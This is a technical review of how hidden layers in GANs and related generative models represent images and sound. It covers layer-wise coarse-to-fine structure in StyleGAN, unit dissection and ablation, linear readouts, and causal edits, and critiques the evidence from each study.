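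The second measurement suggests that the early layer distributions are narrow clouds far from the origin. If the features are a fixed mean vector plus independent variation in many dimensions, a similarity of 0.99 means that the variation accounts for about 1% of their average squared length. Cosine similarity can't show the form of this variation. It could be a single Gaussian or a set of clusters, and a later block could amplify it. Principal component analysis would show the form better because it subtracts the mean first. Hyun and colleagues used it to make pictures of the features at each block, which changed little across the early blocks.

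### Pieces, loops and voids

Topological summaries capture features that dimension and covariance miss, such as the hole in the ring. The standard method, persistent homology, connects every pair of samples closer than a distance r, then gradually increases r. At first, every sample is a separate piece. As r grows, pieces merge, and loops and hollow spaces appear and later fill in. Features that last over a wide range of r probably reflect the shape of the distribution, while short-lived ones are usually due to chance in the sampling.

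Chaudhuri, Simmons and Abdelrazek (2024), in *Quantifying Manifolds*, used this method to measure the 32 × 32 cat images that a small convolutional GAN generated at successive stages of training. The summaries for pieces, loops and voids moved towards those of the real images, with pieces converging fastest. The estimated dimension of the generated images started too low and rose towards the estimate for the real images, about 23.

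Feng and colleagues warned that the noise may have too few dimensions for detailed images. They proved that if the generator's output has a lower dimension than the data, either the generator's slope is unbounded or its output stays far from the data distribution. The cat generator has 100 noise inputs, which would be more than enough for data of about 23 dimensions. But estimates from samples tend to miss fine variation, and large photographs of faces may need far more dimensions.

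Chaudhuri and colleagues measured only finished images, so their results don't show what happens from layer to layer. The layer-by-layer studies they list concern convolutional networks, and the one earlier topological study of GANs they mention examined only the connected pieces of image sets. Persistent homology needs only the distances between samples, so a researcher could apply it to the activation matrix of every layer in a generator.

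Such a study would face some difficulties. In a generator with Gaussian noise, any separate pieces would appear only because too few samples fell on the bridges between clusters. If the layers of StyleGAN2's mapping network are invertible, they cannot create or remove true loops or voids, so any change in the summaries would come from stretching. High dimensions also make the results less distinct. Nearly all distances between samples from a standard Gaussian in 256 dimensions are between 20 and 25, so most samples join together over a narrow range of r.

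## Do image generators settle coarse structure before fine detail?

The design of a convolutional image generator suggests, but doesn't guarantee, that early layers set a picture's layout and later layers add the detail. The generator starts from a small grid of features and enlarges it in steps. DCGAN's first grid has only 4 × 4 positions, but its 1,024 feature maps hold 16,384 numbers in total, more than the 12,288 in the finished image, so the grid has room for fine detail from the start.

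In most experiments, generators settle shape before colour. This only partly supports the idea that they settle coarse structure before fine detail, because the overall colour of a picture is one of its coarsest properties.

### A small image in every hidden layer

*Forward Super-Resolution* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2021) formalizes this idea by supposing that real images come from an unknown ReLU network whose hidden layers contain smaller versions of the image. In this network, a fixed linear map turns each hidden layer's activations into a picture, and deeper layers give larger pictures. More precisely, for each hidden layer l with activations G_l(z), there is a matrix W_l such that W_l G_l(z), with z drawn at random, has the same distribution as real images reduced to resolution l.

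The formal version cuts each image into patches of d numbers. For a single patch,

X_l = W_l S_l,  with S_l = ReLU(V_l S_(l−1) − b_l),

where X_l is the patch, S_l holds its activations, and S_(l−1) collects the activations of the connected patches one level below. At the lowest level, the noise z takes the place of S_(l−1).

The formal version also assumes that the columns of W_l are perpendicular and have unit length. W_lᵀW_l is then the identity matrix, so S_l = W_lᵀX_l, which means the layer's activations S_l can be computed from the small image X_l. The next level depends only on those activations, so each small image determines the next larger one, and the smallest determines the full-size image. Real photographs don't behave this way, since two pictures of a lawn with different blades of grass can shrink to the same thumbnail. Allen-Zhu and Li made the assumption for simplicity. Without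 it, a hidden layer could hold detail that W_l leaves out of the small image.

The theorem also requires sparse activations. If a patch has m channels, then for almost every z at most k of them are on, with k much smaller than m. Up to factors that depend on k, any one channel is on with probability at most about 1/m, and any two are on together with probability at most about 1/m². The bound on pairs suits image patches, because a patch that contains a horizontal edge is less likely to contain a vertical one too. Different patches can depend on each other in any way, so the assumption doesn't restrict the overall layout.

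Allen-Zhu and Li call this sparse coding, but it differs from the grammar's formula of that name because the activations here are never negative and are mostly zero, as expected after ReLU. In a DCGAN they trained, the activations were sparser than at random initialisation, although the loss didn't reward sparsity.

### What the theorem proves

Suppose the real images come from a target network G* of this form, with a fixed number of layers and some milder technical conditions. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that GAN training can then find a generator G such that, with high probability,

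‖G*(Uz) − G(z)‖ ≤ ε

for all but a negligible share of noise vectors. The numbers of samples and computing steps grow no faster than a fixed power of d/ε. U is an orthonormal change of the noise, so Uz is again standard Gaussian. The theorem has to allow for it because nobody observes the z behind a training image.

The proof also shows that the learned hidden activations at z are close to the target's activations at Uz, up to the order of the channels. Each training example contains the same image at every resolution, so the data constrain every layer directly. Matching outputs alone wouldn't guarantee that the hidden activations are close.

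The training procedure in the proof also differs from ordinary GAN training. It works upwards from the lowest resolution and uses separate discriminators for separate parts of the generator:

- For the output matrix W_l, the discriminator selects patches that respond strongly to one feature and compares their averages in real and generated images.
- For the first hidden layer, one discriminator compares how often and how strongly each unit is on, and another compares pairs of units. The pre-activations here are jointly Gaussian, so these statistics are enough to determine their distribution.
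- For each higher layer, the discriminator receives images at two neighbouring resolutions and tests whether the larger one follows from the smaller one as it does in real data.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, the output matrices start from a rough estimate computed from the data. An ordinary GAN instead starts from random weights, has a single discriminator, and usually receives only full-size images. The theorem therefore shows that a coarse-to-fine distribution is learnable, but not that ordinary training produces coarse-to-fine layers. Allen-Zhu and Li call their result very preliminary and list training with a single discriminator as an open problem.

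### Churches and faces at several resolutions

To illustrate the hypothesis, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a DCGAN with four hidden layers on photographs of churches. They gave each hidden layer its own linear output and made smaller versions of the real photographs by averaging neighbouring pixels. Multi-scale training gave every output a training signal, and the network learned to produce churches at each resolution. This shows that a DCGAN can settle coarse structure before fine detail, but the training directly rewards it for doing so.

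A test on faces is more informative. The generator's output at each size had to follow the distribution of real faces at that size, but no explicit rule required the small faces to be reduced copies of the large one. The generator produced reduced copies anyway, which Allen-Zhu and Li took as a sign that adding detail to a smaller image may be the easiest way to generate a large one. Training may still have encouraged the sizes to agree, because the discriminator in the multi-scale method they cite receives all sizes of a sample together and can penalise a large face that doesn't match the small one.

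They also trained a generator one level at a time. They trained the first hidden layer and its output on 8 × 8 images, froze both, and then repeated this with a new layer at 16 × 16, 32 × 32 and 64 × 64. Each new layer added detail to the frozen coarse features. For more complicated images, they expect errors at low resolution to spread to higher resolutions unless the lower layers keep learning. When they trained the lower layers first and then all layers together, the lower features improved, although their weights changed only slightly.

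A stricter test would be to train an ordinary generator on full-size images alone, fit a linear map from each hidden layer to smaller copies of the images it generates, and measure the error on new samples.

### How much each resolution adds in StyleGAN2

StyleGAN2 nearly has the setup for such a test. *StyleSpace Analysis* (2020) describes a convolution at each resolution that converts the features there into a colour image. The generator enlarges these images and adds them up. The discriminator receives only the sum, so the partial images don't have to resemble small photographs. The latent vector w also adjusts the convolution's weights for every sample, so the conversion isn't a fixed linear map.

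*Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019), which introduced StyleGAN2, measured how much the pixel values from each resolution vary between samples. Low resolutions accounted for most of this variation early in training, and higher resolutions contributed more later. In the first version of a generator for 1024 × 1024 faces, the last resolution did little more than sharpen a 512 × 512 image. It contributed more after the researchers doubled the number of feature maps in the high-resolution layers.

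These shares show which step adds pixel values to the image, but a much earlier step can determine what those pixels depict. For example, a 512 × 512 layer might draw most of a nose after a 16 × 16 layer has fixed its position and shape. The shares can also mislead when contributions cancel. If one resolution brightens a region and the next darkens it by the same amount, both have a large share even though the image doesn't change.

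The shift towards higher resolutions during training is also separate from the order in which the layers build an image. A generator might learn coarse structure first and still produce much of it in its late layers once trained.

### Codes and activations

Most other evidence comes from changing the inputs to StyleGAN's layers. *CoralStyleCLIP* (2023) writes the computation in StyleGAN2 as

f_l = Φ_l(f_(l−1), w_l),

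where f_l are the features, or activations, at layer l, Φ_l is the layer's computation, and w_l is the code that the layer receives. The starting grid f_0 is a learned constant. *Generative Fields* (2025) calls the features the content signal and the codes the style signal. In ordinary sampling, every w_l is a copy of the same w, but a researcher can give different layers different codes.

Suppose w_1 sets the layout of a room and w_2 sets its colours. Changing w_2 alters only the colours, but the activations f_2 carry the layout from f_1 as well as the colours. Changing a layer's code therefore shows what the layer can still alter, and reading its activations shows what information has reached it, but neither result implies the other.

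### Layout, objects and colour in generated rooms

Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, treat the latent codes fed to the layers as the "generative representation", although their abstract refers to activations. They generated scenes with StyleGAN and used existing image classifiers to score them for properties such as room type and indoor lighting. They then fitted a linear readout of the code for each property, using a flat boundary in latent space to separate codes that produce the property from codes that don't.

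Such a boundary can exist for a property that the code doesn't control, so they added an intervention that they call re-scoring. It moves each code a distance λ = 2 in the direction n_i, perpendicular to the boundary, and measures the average rise in the classifier's score F_i:

Δs_i = (1/K) Σ max(F_i(G(z_k + λn_i)) − F_i(G(z_k)), 0),

where the sum runs over K sampled codes. Applying the move to the codes of only some layers shows where the property responds.

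In a StyleGAN with 14 layers, the bottom layers had the most effect on layout, the next group on objects, the group after that on attributes such as indoor lighting, and the top layers on colour. Yang and colleagues also ran a user study on the edited images, with these results:

| Property | Bottom layers | Lower layers | Upper layers | Top layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
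| Objects | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Attributes | 0% | 5% | 85% | 5% |
| Colour scheme | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% |

The attributes row adds up to only 95% in the paper. The separation is sharp. The user study matters because the re-scoring formula replaces every fall in the score with zero, so random changes raise the average. If a move changes the score only by normal noise with standard deviation σ, Δs_i is still about 0.4σ. Layers that alter the image more may therefore get higher values even for unrelated properties.

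The edits also support this coarse-to-fine order. In a generator trained on several types of room, changing a living room into a bedroom turned the sofa into a bed, while most of the ceiling and floor stayed the same and a lamp remained in place.

### Random routes through a generator

*RPGAN* (Voynov and Babenko, 2019) describes a generator whose layers are easier to compare, trained without labels. Each layer has several versions, grouped in a "bucket", and the input vector is always the same. Each sample takes a random route through one version from every bucket, so the choice of route replaces the noise. A model for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, had five buckets of 40 versions each, giving 40⁵, or about 102 million, possible routes. An extra loss term keeps the versions in a bucket from becoming identical.

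To study one layer, the researchers varied the version in that layer's bucket and fixed those in all the others. They measured the perceptual similarity of the resulting images and the difference between their colour histograms, averaging over 100 routes. The first bucket caused the least variation by both measures and mostly affected an object's position, viewpoint or small deformations. The middle buckets had the most effect on content. The last layers mainly changed colour and did not affect shape.

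The first layer in this account does less than the bottom layers in Yang and colleagues' room generators. Voynov and Babenko used a model of anime faces with 20 versions of a layer in each bucket, and trained classifiers to tell from the finished image which version the model had used. Accuracy was 5% for the first bucket, no better than chance, and 21% for the second, but at least 99% for the third, fourth and fifth. So the first layer hardly settled anything, coarse or fine, much like the early blocks of Hyun and colleagues' transformer GAN.

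The order isn't universal. On handwritten digits, the first two of four buckets mostly determined which digit appeared. Voynov and Babenko concluded that a layer's role depends on both the data and the architecture.

Random routes resemble StyleGAN's codes, because both feed new variation into every layer. An ordinary generator with noise only at its first layer has no such inputs, so Voynov and Babenko checked one by adding random noise to the weights of one layer at a time. The results seemed to match those from RPGAN, with content damaged most by noise in the middle layers and colour by noise in the last ones. But the noisy images were poor, and those of coloured digits were hard to interpret at either of two noise levels. Voynov and Babenko warned that noise injection alone isn't enough to interpret a generator. The check is also weak because a viewer who already knows the RPGAN results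 can fairly easily find the same pattern in bad images.

*Navigating the GAN Parameter Space for Semantic Image Editing* (2020) also changes the weights of one layer at a time, but in directions chosen for their interpretable effects. In a StyleGAN2 trained on horses, changes to early layers affected body size and leg length, and changes to middle layers affected smaller shapes such as the head. Changes to later layers affected local colours, and changes to the last layers affected the lighting of the whole picture. This order matches the results from codes, although the examples show only one selected effect per layer.

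### Where gloss and painting style enter

Off-the-shelf classifiers can confuse related properties of a photograph. In *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering*, Jimenez-Navarro, Masia and Serrano (2026) avoided using such classifiers by making a data set with known labels. It contains 10,080 pictures of painted objects, one for every combination of 20 shapes, four illuminations, seven levels of gloss, six colours and three painting styles. They trained a StyleGAN2 on the pictures without using the labels, then froze it and trained an encoder that gives each picture 16 codes, one for each layer. The generator can reconstruct the picture from these codes.

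For each layer, they measured how much its code X reveals about a property Y once the other properties Z are known:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z).

H is entropy, or uncertainty. If Y is gloss, the first term is the uncertainty about gloss when shape, illumination, colour and style are known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the code is also known. A finite sample tends to produce some apparent information by chance, so they repeated the calculation with shuffled labels and subtracted the average result.

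| Layers | Property in the codes |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | shape and illumination |
| 6 | gloss |
| 8 | painting style |
| 9–15 | colour |

In StyleGAN's usual layout, the code for layer 6 enters at 32 × 32 and the code for layer 8 at 64 × 64. Moving the codes at early, middle and late layers changed the pictures in the same order. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues also used a linear model to predict gloss from layer 6, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true levels on held-out pictures. In a model that used all the layers, shuffling the layer 6 codes worsened the predictions most.

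The table describes the encoder's codes. With ordinary samples, every layer receives the same w, so the measured information would be identical at all 16 layers. The differences arise because the encoder has learned to put each property in the layers where the generator responds to it. The exact amounts should also be treated with caution, because once shape, illumination, colour and style are fixed, only seven pictures remain, one for each level of gloss. With so few pictures, an estimate for codes of 512 numbers depends heavily on the estimator's assumptions.

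Illumination comes early in the painted pictures, whereas Yang and colleagues found indoor lighting in the upper layers, and the horse generator changed global lighting in its last layers. But these are different properties. Illumination in the painted pictures includes the direction of the light, which determines where light and shadow fall on an object. Indoor lighting may be closer to an overall change in tone.

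Results on biological images fit the same order. *Bridging the Genotype-Phenotype Gap with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trained 14-layer StyleGAN models on images of human retinas, pigeon irises, rice plants and pig body scans, then searched each layer's codes for directions that correlate with genes. In layers 0 and 1, the first two, it found directions for the position of the optic disc in the retina and the height of rice plants. Layer 4 changed both body shape and fat in pigs. Layers 10 to 13 changed the colour of retinas, the colour and texture of pigeon irises and the brightness of the pig scans.

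Liu and colleagues assign texture and colour to the final layers. Their evidence is a set of selected examples that they interpreted by eye. They had 420 combinations of direction and layer for the retinas alone, but they don't report what share of these follows the pattern.

### Overall colour comes late

In StyleGAN, the codes with the most effect on the colour scheme enter near the end of the network, which is hard to reconcile with the forward super-resolution hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, a linear readout of an early layer should produce a small thumbnail of the final image with the right colours. An 8 × 8 pixel thumbnail of a bedroom, for example, is too small to show recognisable furniture but still shows the colour of the walls. If a researcher changes only the late codes, the thumbnail changes but the early activations don't, so no readout of those activations can be right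 in both cases.

In ordinary sampling, every layer receives the same w, so the early activations may carry enough information about w to predict the wall colour, even though the early layers don't set it. A StyleGAN could pass a linear readout test on ordinary samples but fail when someone changed the late codes. Allen-Zhu and Li's church generator has no late codes, because its noise enters only at the start. Its training also requires small images with realistic colours, so information about colour has to be available early.

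The pig scans show that a late change can be large as well as global. The direction at layer 10 brightens the whole body, and because brighter pixels mean more fat in these scans, it represents a fatter animal. In these generators, "coarse to fine" describes shape fairly well, from layout to smaller parts, but describes colour and brightness poorly.

### Detail that sticks to the pixel grid

*Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), which introduced StyleGAN3, reports that fine detail in StyleGAN2 often fails to move with the coarse features. As a generated face turns or shifts, hair and skin texture can stay at the same pixel coordinates while the head moves. The late layers evidently use pixel position as well as the coarse features to place fine detail.

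The paper traces the problem mainly to aliasing, an error in which detail too fine for a grid appears as a false pattern tied to that grid. Layers can also pick up their position from the image borders and from the random numbers that StyleGAN2 adds at each pixel. StyleGAN3 filters its features more carefully and removes these other cues, so its detail moves with the surface.

A generator could meet Allen-Zhu and Li's definition of forward super-resolution exactly, with a correct small image in every layer, and still draw texture that sticks in place when the head moves. Under that definition, the matrices and biases can differ from patch to patch, so the same coarse features can produce different hair at different positions.

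## Can the contents of a hidden layer be named, and does changing them change the output?

Researchers can name many units in the middle layers of a scene generator, because these units are active mainly where one kind of object appears in the picture. Switching off a small set of units for the same kind of object often removes that object. The names are only approximate, though. Most edits also create activations that the generator would never produce from noise, so an edit can reveal abilities that the generator doesn't normally use.

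Most of the StyleGAN experiments on layout and colour changed the codes that enter each layer. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) instead worked on the activations themselves, in Progressive GANs that generate rooms and churches. They treated each feature map as one unit.

### Matching units to objects

To name a unit, Bau's team recorded its feature map for many generated images, enlarged each map to the size of the image and marked the pixels where it exceeded a threshold. A segmentation network, trained on labelled photographs, marked the pixels that show each class of object. The score for unit u and class c is their intersection over union:

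IoU(u, c) = E|M_u ∧ S_c| / E|M_u ∨ S_c|,

where M_u is the unit's mask, S_c is the mask for the class, and the averages run over noise vectors. The numerator counts pixels that both masks cover, and the denominator counts pixels that at least one covers. The threshold is the one that makes the two masks most informative about each other on a separate set of images. Each unit takes the name of its best-scoring class.

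One unit in a dining room generator matched tables with a score of 0.34, even though the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. Two masks of equal size with that score share about half their pixels. Usually, many units match the same object. In layer 3 of the dining room generator, 31 of 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, and in layer 4 of a living room generator, 65 of 512 matched sofas.

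A unit counted as matching a class if it scored above 0.05 and classified more than 75% of pixels correctly. These criteria are lenient for large objects. If an object covers 15% of the image, a mask of a random 12% of pixels would meet them, with a score of 0.07 and 77% of pixels correct. For an object that covers 1% of the image, a random mask can't score above 0.01, so unit names that refer to small objects are more reliable.

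Bau, Zhu and colleagues, in *Visualizing and Understanding Generative Adversarial Networks*, a short version of the study, counted the classes that had at least one matching unit in layer 4:

| Generator | Objects | Parts of objects | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference rooms | 12 | 27 | 4 |
| Dining rooms | 10 | 29 | 2 |
| Kitchens | 6 | 34 | 2 |
| Churches | 7 | 13 | 2 |

Many of the "parts" are simply the top, bottom, left or right half of an object.

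The living room generator has 14 internal convolutional layers. In the first, only two units matched anything, and both tended to match the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 had many units that matched objects and their parts. From layer 10 on, units matched materials, edges and colours. This progression roughly follows the order in which StyleGAN's codes take effect.

Bau and colleagues also asked people to describe the 512 units in layer 4 of a living room generator, using the images that activated each unit most. For 201 units, at least half the descriptions used the same word. For the other 311, no word appeared in half the descriptions. The automatic method gave a confident name to 154 of the 201 units, and most raters accepted 149 of those names. People had seen only the top 20 images for each unit, while the automatic method had used 1,000. One of the other five units looked like a sofa unit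 in its top images but responded more often to ceilings in the larger sample, so a unit's strongest responses can suggest the wrong name.

### Switching units off

A unit that matches an object may not help to produce it. To test this, Bau and colleagues ablated a set of units U by setting their activations to zero, or inserted it by setting them to their average values at places where the object appears. The average causal effect is the difference in how much of class c the segmentation network then finds:

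δ(U → c) = E[s_c(x_inserted)] − E[s_c(x_ablated)].

The team divided this difference by the usual frequency of the class so that rare and common objects could be compared. The difference combines the gain from insertion with the loss from ablation, so a set of units can score well through either effect alone.

There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, too many to test, so the researchers gave each unit a weight between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly the edit affects it. They adjusted the weights by gradient descent to raise the causal effect, with a penalty on large weights, and kept the 20 units with the largest weights.

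In a conference room generator, ablating 20 units removed most people, curtains or windows, depending on which units were chosen. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely disappeared. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggested that the generator has learned which objects a scene must contain, because a conference room needs chairs and building codes require bedroom windows. But they always ablated 20 units, and if a generator uses 60 units to produce chairs, 40 would still be working. A fair test would ablate more units until each object disappeared, then compare how many units each object required.

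The method also let a person identify, in about ten minutes, 20 units in layer 4 whose most strongly activating images contained visible defects. Ablating these units improved the Fréchet inception distance from 43.16 to 27.14, and people preferred the repaired image 72.4% of the time. Ablating 20 random units left the distance at 43.17, which shows that the improvement depends on which units are removed. The test used generated images that strongly activated the faulty units, so the improvement is probably smaller for ordinary samples.

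### Why a door won't appear in the sky

In the church generator, the researchers inserted 20 door units at a single position in layer 4. When that position was on a building, this often produced a door whose size, material and orientation suited the wall. If a door was already there, it could grow. No door appeared when the position was in the sky or on a tree.

To trace the effect of the door activations, Bau and colleagues measured how much each later layer changed. The change grew until layer 12, and its effect on the last layers was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. Later layers therefore combine the door activations with their surroundings. A single ReLU unit can do this. If d is 1 where the door units are on and b is 1 on a building, then ReLU(d + b − 1) is 1 only when both are present. Nobody has shown that the church generator uses such a unit, and Bau and colleagues listed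 how it suppresses doors in the sky as an open question.

They say later layers can "veto" a door, which suggests that the generator has learned a rule against doors in the sky. A simpler explanation is that the later layers never received door activations surrounded by sky during training, so they never learned to draw a door there. The insertion test can't distinguish between these explanations.

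### Reading the whole picture with a linear map

Object names also need not belong to single units. Xu and Zheng (2021), in *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, fitted a linear readout to all the feature maps together:

S = Σ_i up(T_i x_i),

where x_i holds the feature maps of layer i, T_i is a learned matrix, and "up" enlarges the result to the size of the image. For each pixel, S contains one score per class, and the highest score gives the label. A pretrained segmentation network supplied the labels for 51,200 generated images, and 10,000 others served as the test set. The generators were a Progressive GAN, StyleGAN and StyleGAN2.

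The linear readout's performance was within 3.5% of that of two nonlinear readouts for faces, in relative terms, and the gap was larger but under 8% for bedrooms and churches. Nonlinear processing therefore adds little, which supports the claim that the feature maps make these labels easy to read. A readout for StyleGAN2 trained on only 16 labelled face images also reached 88.1% of the fully trained readout's performance.

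At each pixel, the activations from all layers form one long vector, and each class has a direction in the same space. The pixel belongs to the class whose direction gives the largest dot product with that vector, so each class occupies a cone with its tip at the origin. *Extracting Semantic Knowledge from GANs with Unsupervised Learning* (2022) finds classes by clustering under a stricter condition, that one flat boundary must separate each class from all the others together. For example, a linear classifier with three scores can label three groups in a row, but no single flat boundary separates the middle group from both neighbours.

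A successful readout doesn't show where the generator determines what an object is. Xu and Zheng combined nearly all the layers, including those just before the output, so the late layers could supply much of the accuracy. The readout may also reproduce the segmentation network's mistakes. Measuring how much of the readout's accuracy comes from training would require an untrained control.

A readout also doesn't prove that later layers use the direction it finds. Xu and Zheng edited images by searching for a latent vector whose readout matches a layout the user drew. This shows that the readout follows the image as the latent vector changes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the readout's directions, because a new latent vector also changes many other activations.

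### Depth maps from a fixed offset

StyleGAN can also draw a depth map of its own scene. Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023), in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, searched for an offset d such that

G(w + d) ≈ the depth map of G(w)

for every w. Other offsets gave surface normals, which record the direction each surface faces, as well as shading, albedo (the surface's own colour) and masks for single objects. The generator's weights stayed fixed. A search used about 2,000 generated scenes, though 200 were often enough, with a pretrained predictor supplying the target maps. It took under two minutes on one graphics processor.

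Unlike a linear readout, the offset changes the codes that enter every layer, and the generator itself produces the depth map. The experiment shows that a small change of input can make the same weights produce a bedroom's depth map instead of the bedroom. It doesn't show that the generator computes depth while generating an ordinary bedroom, because the offset changes the computation in every layer.

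These imaginary rooms had no true depth measurements, so Bhattad and colleagues scored each method by its agreement with a predictor called ZoeDepth. StyleGAN had an average error of 0.102, compared with 0.124 to 0.139 for other predictors. But the search had fitted StyleGAN's offset to ZoeDepth, which gave it an advantage over the other predictors. For surface normals, the search also fitted the offset to the reference, but StyleGAN's error was still about 60% higher than the other methods' errors.

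The researchers searched for an offset that would make StyleGAN swap the left and right halves of the picture and failed to find one. This rules out the possibility that an offset can make StyleGAN perform every image task. However, the test is a weak control because swapping halves moves content across the image, whereas a depth map keeps every object in place. An arbitrary recolouring that keeps the layout would be a harder test.

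The offsets also don't work reliably on real photographs, because current methods for finding a photograph's latent vector return vectors that the offsets don't suit.

### Finding speech sounds in a time series

Sound gives a way to read a layer without fitting anything. Beguš and Zhou (2021), in *Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers of generative CNNs trained on waveforms*, averaged all the feature maps in a layer after ReLU:

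(1/n) Σ_i C_i,

where C_i is the i-th of n maps. The result is one time series per layer, which covers the same second or so of audio as the finished sound. Phoneticians can then measure it with their usual software.

In a WaveGAN trained on short English syllables, the average of the fourth hidden layer, which is the last, showed the hiss of an [s], the silence of a consonant such as [p], and the regular vibration of a vowel. In 25 generated samples, vowel durations measured in this layer explained 97% of the variation in vowel durations in the output.

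A second model, trained on words with and without a repeated first syllable, showed how loudness and pitch develop. The table gives their correlations with the same property in the output:

| Hidden layer | Time points | Loudness | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 0.82 | 0.55 |

The outline of loudness appears in earlier layers than pitch, partly because of the architecture. A time series needs at least two points per cycle to show a vibration. Layer 2 has 256 points for about a second of sound, so it can't directly show a pitch above roughly 128 Hz, which is below the pitch of many voices. It could still encode pitch another way, such as through which feature maps are active.

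Averaging can also distort what the layer contains. If one map contains the positive half of a wave, ReLU(sin t), and another contains the negative half, ReLU(−sin t), their average is |sin t|/2, which repeats twice as fast as the original wave. Beguš and Zhou found that their software sometimes gave double or half the true pitch, though noise in the signal could also explain this.

To test for causation, the researchers changed one of the 100 noise inputs, which an earlier study had linked to [s]. As they moved it from 5 to −15, four spikes grew in the first layer's average, and so did the part of each later layer that corresponds to the hiss of the [s]. In the earlier study, 87% of outputs contained an [s] at −15 and 96% at −25.

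In training, however, this input is always between −1 and 1. Its standard deviation is about 0.58, so −15 is 26 standard deviations from the mean. Setting it to −1, the edge of that range, raised the share of outputs with an [s] only modestly. The input does affect [s], but its near-perfect control comes from values outside the training range.

### Changing a rule for every output

Editing weights changes every picture the generator makes, rather than one at a time as editing activations does. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau et al., 2020) treats one layer's weight matrix W as a memory that returns an output pattern for each input pattern, or key. To replace church towers with trees, one finds the key k* for towers and changes W so that it returns v*, the pattern for trees.

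Many weight matrices satisfy W′k* = v*. The one that changes the outputs for other keys least, on average, is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / m, with m = k*ᵀC⁻¹k*,

where C = E[kkᵀ] is the average of kkᵀ over the layer's ordinary inputs. The mean squared change for those inputs is then 1/m times the squared change for k*. For a layer with 512 inputs, m averages 512, so the typical side effect is about 0.2% of the intended change. Rarer patterns have a larger m and are easier to change cleanly.

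The calculation uses only averages, so a few patterns can change much more than the rest. An input that resembles a tower changes almost as much as a tower does. This lets one example become a general rule, but it also means that some chimneys may turn into trees. A successful weight edit shows that the key takes part in producing towers. But the editor chose the new weights to get the desired result, so the edit is weaker evidence of how the original network arrived at its own rule.

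### Edits that leave the layer distribution

The speech experiment is an extreme case of a general problem. Setting even one hidden unit to zero can produce activations that no noise vector can produce. Suppose the first dense layer, h = Wz + b, has far more units than noise inputs, and one unit is set to zero. The other units normally determine z completely, and z determines the original value of the edited unit. No noise vector can therefore produce the edited activations unless that unit was already zero.

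Pividori, Grinblat and Uzal (2019), in *Exploiting GAN Internal Capacity for High-Quality Reconstruction of Natural Images*, showed how much the later layers can do with such activations. They split BigGAN after its first dense layer and tried to reproduce 1,000 real photographs in two steps:

1. Find the noise vector z* whose image is closest to the photograph.
2. Keep z* fixed, and add a displacement δ to the dense layer's activations to bring the image closer, with a penalty on the total size of δ.

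After step 1, the images were related to the photographs but clearly different. The search itself worked, because it recovered 1,000 generated images almost perfectly. After step 2, the error for real photographs was nearly as low as for generated images. BigGAN's later layers can therefore produce many images that require activations its first layer never outputs.

An ablation or insertion could rely on the same unused capacity, and would then show what the later layers can do with unusual activations rather than what they do in an ordinary sample. The distance from ordinary activations seems to matter. In Pividori and colleagues' experiment, the search without the penalty still matched the target photograph, but shifting the activations in any direction degraded the image. With the penalty, moving in a straight line between reconstructions gave a smooth series of plausible images.

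This partly answers the objection. Moving activations outside the layer's distribution doesn't by itself ruin an edit, provided they stay close to it. In *GAN Dissection*, ablating 20 random units left image quality unchanged, which also supports this. Insertion needs its own control, such as setting 20 random units at the same positions to their average values for doors.

Edits through the latent vector, like those of Xu and Zheng, avoid the problem if the vector stays in its usual range. But they change the whole layer at once, so they can't isolate a few units.

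### Objects that never appear

Dissection also can't directly reveal which types of object a generator fails to generate, because a unit can only match objects that appear in the generated images. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) compares how often a segmentation network finds each type of object in real and generated scenes, and reports that generators leave some types out.

An object may be missing from a generator's images for at least two reasons. The later layers may be unable to draw it, or they may never receive the activations that would make them draw it. Pividori and colleagues found that, in many cases, the later layers can model the content of a photograph that no latent vector can reproduce, although researchers often take such a photograph as evidence that the generator can't. Trying to reproduce photographs of the missing object from hidden activations would help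 to distinguish the two causes.

### Causal measurements outside images

Nearly all this evidence comes from images and sound. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, tested whether causal measurements developed on images also work on tables of data, such as census records. They used variational autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses each example into a latent code and a decoder reconstructs the example from that code. They trained each of five designs three times on each of five datasets (four tables and one set of simple synthetic shapes), for 75 models in all.

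The paper's main measure, causal effect strength, changes one latent number at a time and averages the resulting change in the decoder's output. An earlier version moved every number from −3 to 3. If a number's standard deviation is 0.1, that range extends to 30 standard deviations, so the measured effect may come from values that never occur. (The paper gives 300, apparently by dividing by the variance.) The new version moves each number by up to three of its own standard deviations. The speech experiment could benefit from the same correction.

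The average effect was 0.113 for tables and 0.150 for shapes. The gap was largest in the β-VAE, which is trained with a stronger penalty for latent codes that differ from random noise. On a table of adult incomes, its effect was 0.0003, about 1/260 of a standard autoencoder's. Roy and colleagues also found that different groups of input features shared latent numbers more often in tables than in images. In their abstract, they report that the groups were about 50% less separated in tables, but the averages in the paper, 0.092 for tables and 0.125 for images, differ by only 26%.

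The paper's results do not fully support its subtitle, which states that image-domain interpretability fails on tabular data. The β-VAE reconstructed the income table about half as well as the standard model, and its error was almost identical in all three runs, as expected if the decoder ignored its latent code. In that case, a causal effect near zero would be a correct measurement of a failed model. Across all 75 models, causal effect and reconstruction error correlated at −0.89.

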